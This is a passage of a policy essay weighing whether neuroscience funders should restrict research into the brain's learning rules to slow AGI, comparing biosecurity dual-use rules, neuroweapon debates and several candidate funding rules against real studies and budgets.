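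The emulation essay's concern might apply more to another use of the data. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. Researchers fitted it to the MICrONS mouse and used it to study how each neuron's shape and position relate to what it responds to. The network is a partial emulation that uses machine learning to fill in what nobody understands. It predicts how neurons respond to a video but does not learn from experience as a mouse does, so it is still far from the fragments that the essay describes as dangerous.

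### What Flourish hopes to find

Flourish, which raised $500 million in June 2026, is making a similar bet with private money. According to SiliconANGLE, which drew on *Wired*'s original report, the company plans a neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes. Among other subjects, the laboratory will study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that some scientists believe are the cortex's basic processing unit. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. It is also developing a way to train models with less data.

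These are only aims. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, written shortly before the investment was final, notes that Flourish had not demonstrated a working model, a benchmark result or a product. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports a power target of 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses, and adds that the company had not shown a system that matched its ambitions. The investment is evidence that investors think brain maps could help AI, but it is not evidence that the maps actually help.

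Some of what Flourish wants may not depend on the learning rule. The Next Web reports that Flourish is interested in how biological networks save energy, for example by leaving most pairs of neurons unconnected and letting each neuron fire only when its input is strong enough. A wiring map does show the layout of connections. Byrnes's exemption is therefore safer if he is right that the cortex starts out almost blank. If Zador is right that the genome specifies much of an animal's useful wiring, a map of the cortex would show engineers some of that inborn wiring as well as what one mouse happened to learn.

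### What patients have gained

No treatment in use today appears to have come from a map of individual synapses. Coarser maps have been more useful to medicine. Experiments that traced movement circuits in monkeys helped surgeons decide where to place electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease.

A new map of the mouse motor cortex is of this coarser kind. The Allen Institute's *Mapping the motor cortex* says it could help fight ALS and dementia. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, explains that the team analysed 547 experiments tracing where each small part of the motor cortex sends its signals, and found 16 subregions with distinct connections. ALS kills some of the cells that carry commands to the muscles and spares others, and the team hopes the map will help explain why and show how the damage spreads. The hope is sensible, but the map is of healthy mice,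 and nobody has yet used it to design a treatment.

In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the initiative's director, John Ngai, argues more broadly that future treatments aimed at "problem circuits" depend on large public datasets like MICrONS. NIH helped pay for parts of MICrONS and then started a larger programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to map every connection in a mouse brain and to map a human brain in less detail. A mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. The five microscopes used for that sample would need about 250 years to photograph a whole mouse brain, so BRAIN CONNECTS also has to develop faster methods.

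A map of one healthy brain has limited medical value by itself. A laboratory studying epilepsy needs to compare affected tissue with normal tissue, preferably from several animals. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project that may help with such comparisons. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the map of the adult fly brain, now wants to do smaller, comparative projects for scientists in any area of biology who lack the equipment. These projects could help patients sooner than a complete map of a mouse brain would, and they would reveal less about how a cortex is organised.

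In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) judges that the past decade of large projects has delivered better tools but that turning neuroscience into treatments "continues to be hard". If a funder stopped paying for synapse-level mapping of the cortex, patients would therefore lose little in the near term. The loss over several decades is much harder to estimate, because scientists have had a map on this scale for only a few years.

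### Who can use a published map

The MICrONS map already serves both medicine and AI. IARPA funded it to improve AI, and NIH presents it as a foundation for treatments. Ngai also celebrates the likely benefit to AI, writing that the work has "come full circle". Anyone can download the images, the synapses and the recordings. NIH now pays for a service that lets scientists request proofreading of the cells they want to study. Bae and colleagues publish the corrected map every few months, so Flourish also gets any corrections a researcher requests for a study of epilepsy.

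Staff and money also move between the two fields. Jacob Vogelstein left IARPA and later co-founded Catalio Capital, according to The Org's *R. Jacob Vogelstein*. Catalio invests mainly in healthcare but also backs Flourish. It lists Joshua Vogelstein, who won an NIH award for transformative research in 2014, as a co-founder of Flourish. These links make it likely that Flourish would notice a useful public map, though they do not show that it depends on public data.

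A funder's purpose does matter before the work begins, because it affects which tissue the scientists choose and what the animal is doing during recording. IARPA wanted better image recognition, so it paid to map a piece of visual cortex. A funder who shared Byrnes's priorities could start by mapping the hypothalamus, which makes up only a few per cent of a mouse's brain and matters for obesity and sleep disorders. That map would contain almost nothing about how the cortex learns. But the project would probably produce faster microscopes and more accurate tracing software, which a company could then use to map the cortex.

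## What dual-use rules in neuroscience have been able to catch

A faster microscope is a mild example of dual use if it helps with both a study of obesity and a company's search for the brain's algorithms. The US government has had rules for dual-use research in the life sciences since 2012, and wrote them with germs in mind. Officials have had trouble telling harmful projects from useful ones even with deadly viruses, whose dangers are much better understood than those of a learning algorithm. Neuroscientists and ethicists have also debated whether brain research needs its own rules, mostly because they worry about weapons and surveillance.

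### From a list of germs to a test of risk

In 2011 two NIH-funded laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that someone might misuse the published results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In March 2012 the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), defined as life-science research that experts can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm.

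Officials could not easily apply such a broad definition to thousands of grants, so the policy limited the search to projects that met two conditions. A project had to involve one of 15 listed germs and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox. It also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily, resist drugs or infect new species. Officials then judged whether these projects fitted the definition.

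Most neuroscience involves nothing on that list. The main exception was botulinum toxin, which can kill in tiny amounts and which neurologists inject to relieve migraine and post-stroke muscle stiffness. A laboratory trying to make the toxin last longer would have had to consider the seven effects, but one studying how the cortex assigns credit would not, because the mice, microscopes and sugar water it uses are not on the list.

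| Policy | Research it covers |
|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | Work with any of 15 listed germs and toxins that may have any of seven effects |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work likely to create or use enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic |
| Combined policy, 2024 | Work with a longer list of germs and toxins, and with germs of enhanced pandemic potential |
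| Policy of July 2026 | Work with any harmful biological agent that may have any of seven effects and could seriously harm society |

The 2024 policy had little time to work. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered funders to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning research that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous. He also ordered a replacement policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months.

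The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for biological-agent research that has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven effects and could seriously harm society. It has no list of germs. An independent panel must review any project that might fit that description before an agency can fund it. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify, and the university must certify the answer. A false answer can make them ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

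In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the government's health preparedness office, presents the policy as replacing several complex and subjective standards with one clear one. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of such research, told *Science* (2026) that the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could be either too loose or too strict.

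As of early December 2026, the ban is in force, but the procedure for borderline cases apparently is not. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already on hold will stay on hold until NIH issues its own guidance, which was due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its scientists, still showed no guidance and advised them to keep watching for it.

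### Which neuroscientists have to worry

The new policy applies to every life-science project at an institution that takes federal life-science money, so even a laboratory that trims mouse whiskers must now assess its work. It can conclude that the policy doesn't cover that work and continue. Other neuroscientists have more to assess, because the policy's definition of a biological agent includes any virus, or part of one, that can cause disease, as well as prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

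Many laboratories trace the connections between neurons with a rabies virus altered to enter only chosen cells. Changing which cells a virus infects is one of the seven effects. Prion researchers sometimes pass a disease from one species to another to learn whether people could catch it from cattle or deer, and changing the range of hosts counts as the same effect. Most of this work should pass. The tracing virus lacks a gene it needs to spread beyond neighbouring neurons, so it is hard to see how it could harm society at large. But these scientists may have to argue the point before a panel, whereas someone looking for the cortex's learning rule will not. In neuroscience, the policy therefore burdens research into a fatal dementia more than research into learning.

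The policy restricts theorists even less. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the purpose is to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will instead set up a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, because it is concerned that AI might help someone make a dangerous organism. The policy does not address Byrnes's worry that biology might help someone make a dangerous AI.

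Scientists must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, and the government's policy counts an information hazard (harm from knowledge that others could misuse) among the serious consequences that can rule a project out. But this applies only to projects that use a biological agent, such as one to make a flu virus more contagious, so a reviewer would have no grounds to object to a paper explaining how the brain assigns credit.

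### Brain drugs as weapons

The longest-running dual-use debate in neuroscience concerns drugs. Malcolm Dando, an expert on chemical and biological disarmament at the University of Bradford, has warned for years that discoveries about the brain's receptors will help governments design chemicals that sedate, confuse or control people. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas related to the anaesthetic fentanyl to make everyone inside unconscious, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas and the poor medical care that followed.

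In *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the philosophers Nicholas Evans and Jonathan Moreno argue that no gas could reliably incapacitate people without killing some of them. A dose that sedates a fit adult can kill a child, nobody can control how much each person breathes in, and someone who passes out may fall to their death. Two treaties already ban most such weapons, but Evans and Moreno point to a gap in each. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2021, members of the chemical convention narrowed the first gap by voting 85 to 10 that the law enforcement exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

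A ban on the underlying research would have hurt patients. In the 1980s the US Army studied drugs that act on alpha-2 adrenergic receptors as possible incapacitating agents. Doctors prescribe some of these drugs at lower doses for Tourette's syndrome. The same receptors also help vagus nerve stimulation change the cortex, so ending research on them to prevent a weapon might have slowed understanding of a stroke treatment. Evans and Moreno want countries to disclose what their neuroscience programmes are for and the members of both treaties to review advances in neuroscience regularly, but they do not ask anyone to stop such research.

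In *Neuron* in 2018, Marcello Ienca, Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger proposed a biosecurity framework for neuroscience. Their main concern was devices such as brain-computer interfaces, which armies pay to develop, hospitals use and hackers might one day attack. Existing biosecurity rules fit these devices poorly because no listed germ or toxin is involved. They recommended regulation in proportion to the risk, ethical guidelines for neuroscientists, and efforts to raise the profession's awareness of misuse. As the article's title, *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse*, suggests, some military neuroscience ends up helping patients, which is a difficulty for anyone who would simply ban it. DARPA's funding of work on vagus nerve stimulation settings is an example.

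This framework could be more useful for learning research than the DURC policies because it doesn't depend on a list of materials. But it was written for misuse of a device or of a person's brain data, such as reading someone's private information from an implant. It has no test for whether a finding about synapses would help build an AGI.

### Europe's civil-only rule

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme to simulate and study the brain, ended in 2023. Horizon 2020, the EU research fund that supported it for most of that time, required every applicant to focus exclusively on civil applications. Applicants confirmed this in an ethics checklist, and officials could reject a proposal with a military aim.

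The rule was easy to state and gave scientists a clear answer when an army offered to collaborate. But it covered only what the applicants intended, and others could use their published results for anything. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a funder that regulates intentions can hardly prevent hostile uses of well-intentioned research. An implant that lets a paralysed woman move a robotic arm could, at least in theory, let a soldier control several robots at a distance. The article also points out that Israel took part in the project although it had not ratified either weapons treaty.

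The MICrONS brain map would presumably have failed Europe's civil-only test, because IARPA wanted it for intelligence work. The same map would have passed if NIH had paid for it, even though AI developers would have downloaded the same data.

*The Limits of Dual Use* proposes replacing the division between civil and military with four categories of potentially objectionable use: political, security, intelligence and military. A 2015 study shows why the political category might be needed. Researchers passed a weak current through volunteers' foreheads while they sorted names and words, and reported that the current reduced their unconscious bias against outsiders. This is civil research with an attractive aim, but a government might use the same technique to reduce people's hostility toward itself. The Human Brain Project's ethics division adopted the four categories in *Responsible Dual Use*,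 a 2018 opinion.

The article comes closest to Byrnes's subject when it discusses intelligence. It predicts that large brain-mapping projects will lead to "smarter" algorithms, which could recognise faces in moving video and help autonomous weapons choose targets. In these cases the harm comes from a government using the algorithm as it wishes, whereas Byrnes fears an AGI that behaves in ways nobody wants. A company could build such an AGI without any political, security, intelligence or military purpose.

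The four categories are better than the civil-only rule for making scientists think about consequences, but worse for deciding what to fund. Almost any study of emotion, persuasion or decision-making has some conceivable political use. A funder who refused all such studies would refuse much of the research on depression and addiction, and would need another test to refuse only the worrying ones.

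### Twenty-one projects and ten exceptions

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. The government's published terms were much narrower than a rule about research on learning could be. They covered only projects likely to make these three kinds of virus more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. They exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have those effects.

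NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The usual count of affected projects is 21, the number Francis Collins, then NIH's director, gave when the pause ended. Complaints began within days. KBIA (2014), a public radio station in Missouri, reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, had been ordered to stop work that included monitoring the flu viruses then circulating. This work was close to the research the terms were supposed to exempt.

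Scientists studying MERS, which was killing people in the Middle East, had no small animal in which to test drugs and vaccines, because ordinary mice do not catch the virus. One solution is to adapt the virus until it makes mice ill. But that makes it more harmful in a mammal, which is what the pause was meant to prevent.

The terms allowed an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports Collins's figure that 10 of the 21 projects, all on flu or MERS, received exceptions over the following years. Officials therefore later judged nearly half of the projects they had stopped too useful to keep on hold. Stopping them was not necessarily a mistake, since a project can be both dangerous and urgently needed, but the figure shows how much medical research a carefully worded rule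 can halt even when it covers only three kinds of virus.

The exception would help neuroscience less. An outbreak makes a particular experiment urgent, and a researcher can point to the number of people who fell ill last month. Alzheimer's has affected far more people than MERS, but no single study of memory in mice is urgent in that way, because any benefit is probably decades away and depends on many other studies. A funder who copied the 2014 wording would grant few exceptions to projects that patients with brain disorders might eventually need.

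Some people think the pause also stopped too little. With NIH money, the EcoHealth Alliance and scientists in Wuhan had put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus and showed that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics said the pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more contagious. NIH agreed that the project fell outside the rules. Experts were still arguing about the experiment years later, even though they had its methods and results.

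### What "could" does to a rule

The suspensions of 2025 went further. Treatment Action Group (2025), a charity that campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended NIH awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of those 22 because the research might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. According to the charity, most of the suspended studies used standard methods to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. Experts do not usually regard tuberculosis as a pandemic threat because it spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics.

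NIH's infectious disease staff had drawn up a shorter list, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says that the staff's task was to identify projects that could fall under the definition, and that it was not their role to decide which ones did. The pause was to be temporary, and a final decision would follow under the new policy.

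NIH's reading of the order is defensible. Officials who suspect a serious danger may reasonably stop everything doubtful while they work out the details, but that has taken well over a year. After the July 2026 policy came out, *Science* reported that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Others studied only the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly.

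The choice between "is" and "could be" would matter even more for learning research. Few grants are designed to find the cortex's learning algorithm, but many could reveal something about it, including any Alzheimer's study that records from healthy mice. If nervous officials applied the "could be" test, as Memoli did, they would suspend much of the research on memory disorders and then need years to decide which projects could resume.

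### A germ and an idea

A virus can hurt someone on the day it leaves the laboratory. An incapacitating drug has to be manufactured and delivered, but a government with a chemical plant could do both. A learning algorithm could hurt people only if someone recognised which parts of it matter, turned them into a working program, trained the program on a great deal of data and ended up with an AGI that its makers could not control, and each of these steps might fail.

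The official definition of DURC covers only knowledge that someone could directly misapply, which seems to exclude a learning algorithm. A funder's lawyers might dispute what "directly" means, but the word "misapply" also makes the definition hard to apply here. A terrorist who releases a virus is misusing the research. But a company that uses a discovery about the cortex to build better AI is doing what Astera and Flourish hope for, and what many neuroscientists would list as a benefit in their funding applications, so if AGI turns out badly, the harm will come from using the research as intended.

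People who want to restrict learning research can reply that a long path to harm is not reassuring if it ends in human extinction. They can add that ideas are harder to contain than germs. Governments have confined the known stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories, but nobody could confine a learning rule after a journal had published it. A funder who wants to keep such a rule secret therefore has to act before anyone discovers it.

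But a long path also gives governments more opportunities to step in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets scientists study the brain's receptors but bans chemical weapons. Similarly, a government could leave neuroscience alone and regulate the companies that train very capable AI systems. There are far fewer of these companies than neuroscience laboratories, and their computers are easier to find than an idea. This seems to me the better place for controls, if governments are willing to impose them. A neuroscience funder that doubts they will can only withhold its own grants.

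### Lists, reviews and scientists' own judgement

Lists work well for germs because a scientist knows whether there is anthrax in the freezer, and an inspector can check. But a list misses whatever nobody has thought to put on it, which is why the government moved to a test of risk in 2026. Learning research has no material to list, so a funder would have to list questions, such as how neurons receive individual feedback, or methods, such as recording from dendrites while a mouse learns. An official list of the most promising routes to the brain's algorithm would be useful to any company looking for one, even if, as supporters could say, a rough list is fairer than leaving scientists to guess. Listing anthrax did not create this problem because everyone already knew it was deadly.

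The case for judging projects individually is that broad categories contain very different risks. In NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group of the government's biosecurity advisers found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. It recommended that experts from several fields weigh the risks and benefits of each study in that subset. The framework that replaced the pause in December 2017 followed this approach and set eight criteria for funding.

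One criterion required that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch objected that a narrow enough question will always pass. Only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular flu strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, but the answer may not be very useful, because every strain is different. Neuroscience would have the same loophole. Harnett's experiment with mice and a brain-computer interface would have met the criterion easily, because no other method could have answered its question.

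Reviewers also have to predict results. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told *Science* that researchers often can't say in advance what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Reviewers of germ research can start from death rates and past accidents, although the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody collects all the accident records. Some researchers therefore doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks against the benefits, while others answer that people in other fields routinely do this with incomplete data. Reviewers of learning research would have no comparable record. They would have to estimate how much a finding would speed up AGI and how likely AGI is to go wrong, and experts disagree widely about both.

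Suitable reviewers would also be hard to find. The 2026 policy bars people with conflicts of interest from the independent panel, and many of the people best able to judge a new theory of credit assignment have a rival theory or funding from someone who wants to build brain-inspired AI.

Individual review still works better than a list for learning research, because reviewers can read a laboratory's plans and consider what patients might lose. It works best if the rule covers few projects and the penalties are mild. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. He and others fear that the policy's heavy penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work. An Alzheimer's laboratory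 that risked losing federal money for five years might well stop recording from healthy mice, even if a reviewer would have allowed it.

Dando puts much of his hope in educating neuroscientists about misuse, but he doubts that education alone is enough for a problem of this scale. Education has clear advantages for research on learning. The scientist who makes a discovery is the first to know about it and can decide how much to explain. Educating scientists about the risks doesn't require cutting anyone's funding, and it can reach theorists who don't need grants.

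Scientists will sometimes restrain themselves. In 2012, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop the most controversial H5N1 experiments for 60 days, and the halt lasted about a year. But they were a small group who knew each other, and they had good reason to fear that the public would turn against their field. Computational neuroscience is much larger, and most of its members do not believe that their work is dangerous. They may also have more reason to go ahead than virologists, who have little to gain from an experiment they know could start a pandemic. A neuroscientist who learns that a discovery could lead to AGI may decide to start a company.

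## Possible funding rules tried on real studies

A funder who can't rely on scientists to hold back still controls its own grants. Its staff would need a rule they could apply to the applications on their desks, and the arguments so far suggest five:

- Keyword rule: refuse any application whose title, abstract or aims contain "learning rule", "learning algorithm", "credit assignment", "plasticity" or "memory consolidation".
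- Region rule: refuse basic research on the regions that Byrnes says learn (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum), but keep funding disease research there.
- Level rule: fund work on molecules and single cells, but refuse any project that asks what a group of neurons computes or what rule the brain learns by.
- Purpose rule: issue no call for research, and join no programme, whose stated aims include improving AI. Scientists can still propose anything they like under other calls.
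- Output rule: fund experiments, data and analysis, but not the building of a program or chip that learns a task by a rule taken from the brain.

The funding rules can be tested on six studies from earlier sections: the experiment that paired tones with brain stimulation in rats and led to nerve stimulation for stroke; the dopamine recordings and the prediction-error theory that explained them; the search for teaching signals in dendrites; the search for memory genes in flies; the recordings of hippocampal replay; and the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. The table assumes that the scientists described their plans candidly, before anyone knew of a medical use.

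| Rule | What the funder would have cut | What medicine would have lost | What knowledge the funder would have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Rats and tones, dendrites, replay, the mouse map, the dopamine theory | The origin of the stroke device, and some of the basis for sleep stimulation | Less each year, as applicants learned which phrases to avoid |
| Region | Rats and tones, dendrites, replay, the mouse map | The same | Teaching signals and replay, but not the dopamine signal |
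| Level | Rats and tones, dendrites, replay, the dopamine theory, the AI part of the mouse map | The same | Teaching signals and replay, but not rules that work at single synapses |
| Purpose | The mouse map, as IARPA funded it | No treatment so far | Some image-recognition methods |
| Output | Learning programs based on dopamine or replay, the AI part of the mouse map | Some models of addiction and Parkinson's | Working programs, but not the findings behind them |

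Only the fly research passes all five rules. It concerned genes, flies have none of the listed regions, and nobody proposed it as a way to improve AI. Yet it revealed an important part of a learning rule, so a funder could adopt all five rules and still pay for that discovery.

### The hardest verdicts

Three of the rules would have stopped the experiment on rats and tones, which has the best medical record of the six studies. An exemption for disease research would not have covered it, because the rats were healthy and the work on stroke came about 15 years later. Stopping the experiment might have delayed the treatment by some years rather than prevented it, since surgeons already had the nerve stimulator. But someone would still have had to discover that well-timed stimulation changes the cortex.

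The dopamine research shows that a neuron's region is a poor guide to what it does. Schultz recorded from the midbrain, part of the brainstem, which Byrnes counts as steering rather than learning. A funder using the region rule would therefore have paid for the discovery of the brain's best-known teaching signal. Under the level rule, the funder would have paid for the recordings, which Schultz made one neuron at a time, but not for the theory. Refusing the theory would have achieved almost nothing, because anyone with the published recordings and a computer science textbook could have matched the two. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop on how neuroscience can improve AI, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) list Schultz's discovery among neuroscience's contributions to AI, although they acknowledge that computer scientists had worked out the same signal independently.

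The dendrite experiment is the hardest case for the level rule. The researchers measured activity in the branches of individual neurons, so a reviewer who went by the method would call it cell biology and fund it. A reviewer who went by the question would refuse it, because the team wanted to know how the cortex assigns credit. Going by the question seems better, but it would still miss some studies. The experiment on slices of mouse brain that tested O'Reilly's learning rule could pass as a study of how one synapse responds to rising and falling activity, although O'Reilly believes that the whole cortex learns this way.

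Under the purpose and output rules, a funder would pay for both the rat and dendrite experiments. These rules do little harm to medicine mainly because they allow nearly all experiments, including the one closest to what Byrnes fears. They would give him the delay he wants only if finding the brain's learning rule were a small step compared with turning it into a working program.

Zador and colleagues give some reason to think the second step is slow. They complain that important biological findings go unused for years because the engineers who could use them don't understand their significance, and most neuroscientists can't put them in a form that engineers can build. They want fellowships and joint training to close this gap. A funder who adopted the output rule would refuse to help close it. Refusing would sacrifice little and might preserve some of the delay, but an AI company that already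 understood a published finding could write the program without a grant.

The output rule would also hinder medical research. Neuroscientists often write a small learning program to check whether a proposed rule could produce the behaviour they have recorded. Redish's theory of cocaine addiction was one such program, and because it made a clear prediction, other scientists could show that rats don't behave that way. Zador and colleagues hope that within about ten years simplified simulations of a primate brain might help with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. If such a simulation learned from experience as a brain does, the funder would have to refuse it or make an exception. Speech implants would pass, because their decoders learn by ordinary engineering methods.

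A funder who adopted the level rule would have to close or rewrite a current BRAIN Initiative programme. In August 2026 the initiative invited teams to explain how circuits and their cells produce the functions of the brain. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that the programme offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators. NIH expects to make about five awards. The call, NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), requires each team to combine molecular and cellular research with systems neuroscience, and to combine experiments with computation. An application limited to molecules and single cells would not meet these requirements.

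### An invented portfolio

A funder could also give every grant two scores, one for its likely value to patients and one for its risk, and cut the riskiest. The loss to patients would then depend on the correlation between the two scores, which runs from −1 (the riskiest grants are the least valuable) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the riskiest are the most valuable).

The eight grants below are invented and cost the same. The risk scores stay fixed. Each of the other columns contains the same eight medical scores, reordered to give the correlation at the top.

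| Grant | Risk | Medical, correlation −0.5 | Medical, correlation 0 | Medical, correlation 0.5 | Medical, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Medical value lost by cutting A, B and C | | 28% | 39% | 47% | 56% |

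Cutting A, B and C always removes 21 of the 36 points of risk, or 58 per cent. When the risk and medical scores are unrelated, the funder loses 39 per cent of the medical value, about what it would lose by cutting three of the eight grants at random. At a correlation of 0.9, the share of medical value lost is almost as large as the share of risk removed.

A funder that looked at both scores could do better. In the 0.5 column, it could keep A, which is valuable to patients, and cut E instead. That would remove 47 per cent of the risk and lose 31 per cent of the medical value. In the 0.9 column, it would have few chances to make such a swap, because no grant's two scores differ by more than a point.

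The table also spreads the risk fairly evenly, which may be wrong. If A's risk were 80 instead of 8, cutting A would remove 74 per cent of the total risk and lose at most 19 per cent of the medical value in any column. TsviBT's essay on brain emulation describes a situation like this, in which a few projects carry most of the risk. A funder who agreed would need a way to recognise those projects and could keep funding the rest.

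Nobody has measured the correlation for real grants. Among the six studies, the rat experiment led to a treatment but gave AI developers little. The dendrite experiment is the closest to a learning rule and has led to no treatment. This suggests a low correlation, but six well-known studies are far too few to be sure. The correlation may also rise over time, because a full account of how the cortex assigns credit might eventually help stroke patients as well as AI developers.

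Reviewers might not agree on the risk scores either. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives brain-computer interfaces as an example. Some people have told Nielsen, a researcher at Astera, that these are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people. Nielsen recommends that independent assessors from varied backgrounds assess each line of work and reassess it regularly. A funder could do that, but if one assessor gave a brain-computer interface project a risk score of 8 and another gave it 1, the choice of assessor would decide whether the project got the grant.

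### Calls written to serve AI

The purpose rule would harm patients the least, but it would also affect very little funding. Its clearest target is the programme Brain-Inspired Dynamics for Engineering Energy-Efficient Circuits and Artificial Intelligence (BRAID). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic science in the United States, opened it in 2021. In its call for proposals, NSF (2021) asked engineers to use discoveries about biological learning to design new algorithms and devices, and required every team to include an expert in theoretical neuroscience. NSF planned to spend $30 million a year for two years on BRAID and an unrelated topic, engineered living systems, combined.

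In 2022, NSF gave seven BRAID teams $2 million each over four years, a total of $14 million, or $3.5 million a year. NIH's neuroscience grants in 2024 were worth 3,000 times that yearly amount.

Some of the seven projects are close to what Byrnes would like to delay. One, at the University of California San Diego, applies the principles of memory consolidation during sleep to AI that keeps learning. Another, at Stanford, studies how dendrites process sequences of signals in biological and artificial brains. But a third, at the University of Washington, is about devices for "brain restoration and augmentation", so ending this call alone might still have stopped something useful to patients. AI funders and medical funders are also not fully separate, since the NIH BRAIN Initiative advertised BRAID to its own researchers.

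Larger programmes mix the two aims. NSF runs Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience with ten parts of NIH, the US Department of Energy and partners that support joint projects with five other countries. NSF planned to spend at least $5 million a year on it, and possibly $20 million to $30 million. Suitable topics include addiction, neurological disorders and drug discovery, but also learning algorithms and neuroscience that can inform AI. Read strictly, the purpose rule would require NIH to leave the whole programme because of a few phrases. Asking for different wording would be more sensible, and this would be a good time to do so because the programme is closed until NSF issues a new call.

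NIH has also included AI in one of its own notices, which in February 2026 invited proposals in which biological principles inform brain-inspired computing and computational tools help explain the brain and improve health. NIH lists no budget for this topic, though its neurological institute, NINDS, may set some money aside. NIH could comply with the purpose rule by deleting the part about computing. Patients would lose very little, but scientists could still propose the same experiments under NIH's standing calls, so the deletion would stop very little research.

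NSF expected to spend $11 million to $15 million a year on another programme, for neural and cognitive systems research, before it closed. Adding all of that to BRAID's awards and the joint programme at its largest gives less than $50 million a year, equal to under half a per cent of NIH's spending on neuroscience. Much of that money had nothing to do with AI. IARPA's $100 million for MICrONS was much larger than any of these, but no health funder could have cancelled it.

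### What a public funder controls

The other four rules would apply to NIH's main neuroscience budgets. Congress gave NINDS about $2.8 billion for 2026. NINDS's *National Advisory Neurological Disorders and Stroke Council Summary of Meeting* (2026) reports that the institute's base budget has been flat since 2023 and that President Trump has proposed a 7.25 per cent cut for 2027. The House bill would raise the budget by $62 million, to $2.9 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Without a replacement for the expiring Cures Act money, the BRAIN Initiative's budget will fall from $429 million to about $234 million. That would cut research on normal brain circuits by more than the purpose rule could.

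An even larger disruption has already happened without any rule about which subjects to fund. The Transmitter found that NIH awarded 37 per cent fewer new neuroscience grants in 2025 than its average over the previous nine years. New grants from the mental health institute fell from 820 in 2024 to 427, and those from NINDS fell from 1,013 to 816, although the two budgets hardly changed. Together the two institutes made 590 fewer new awards, while ending BRAID would have stopped seven.

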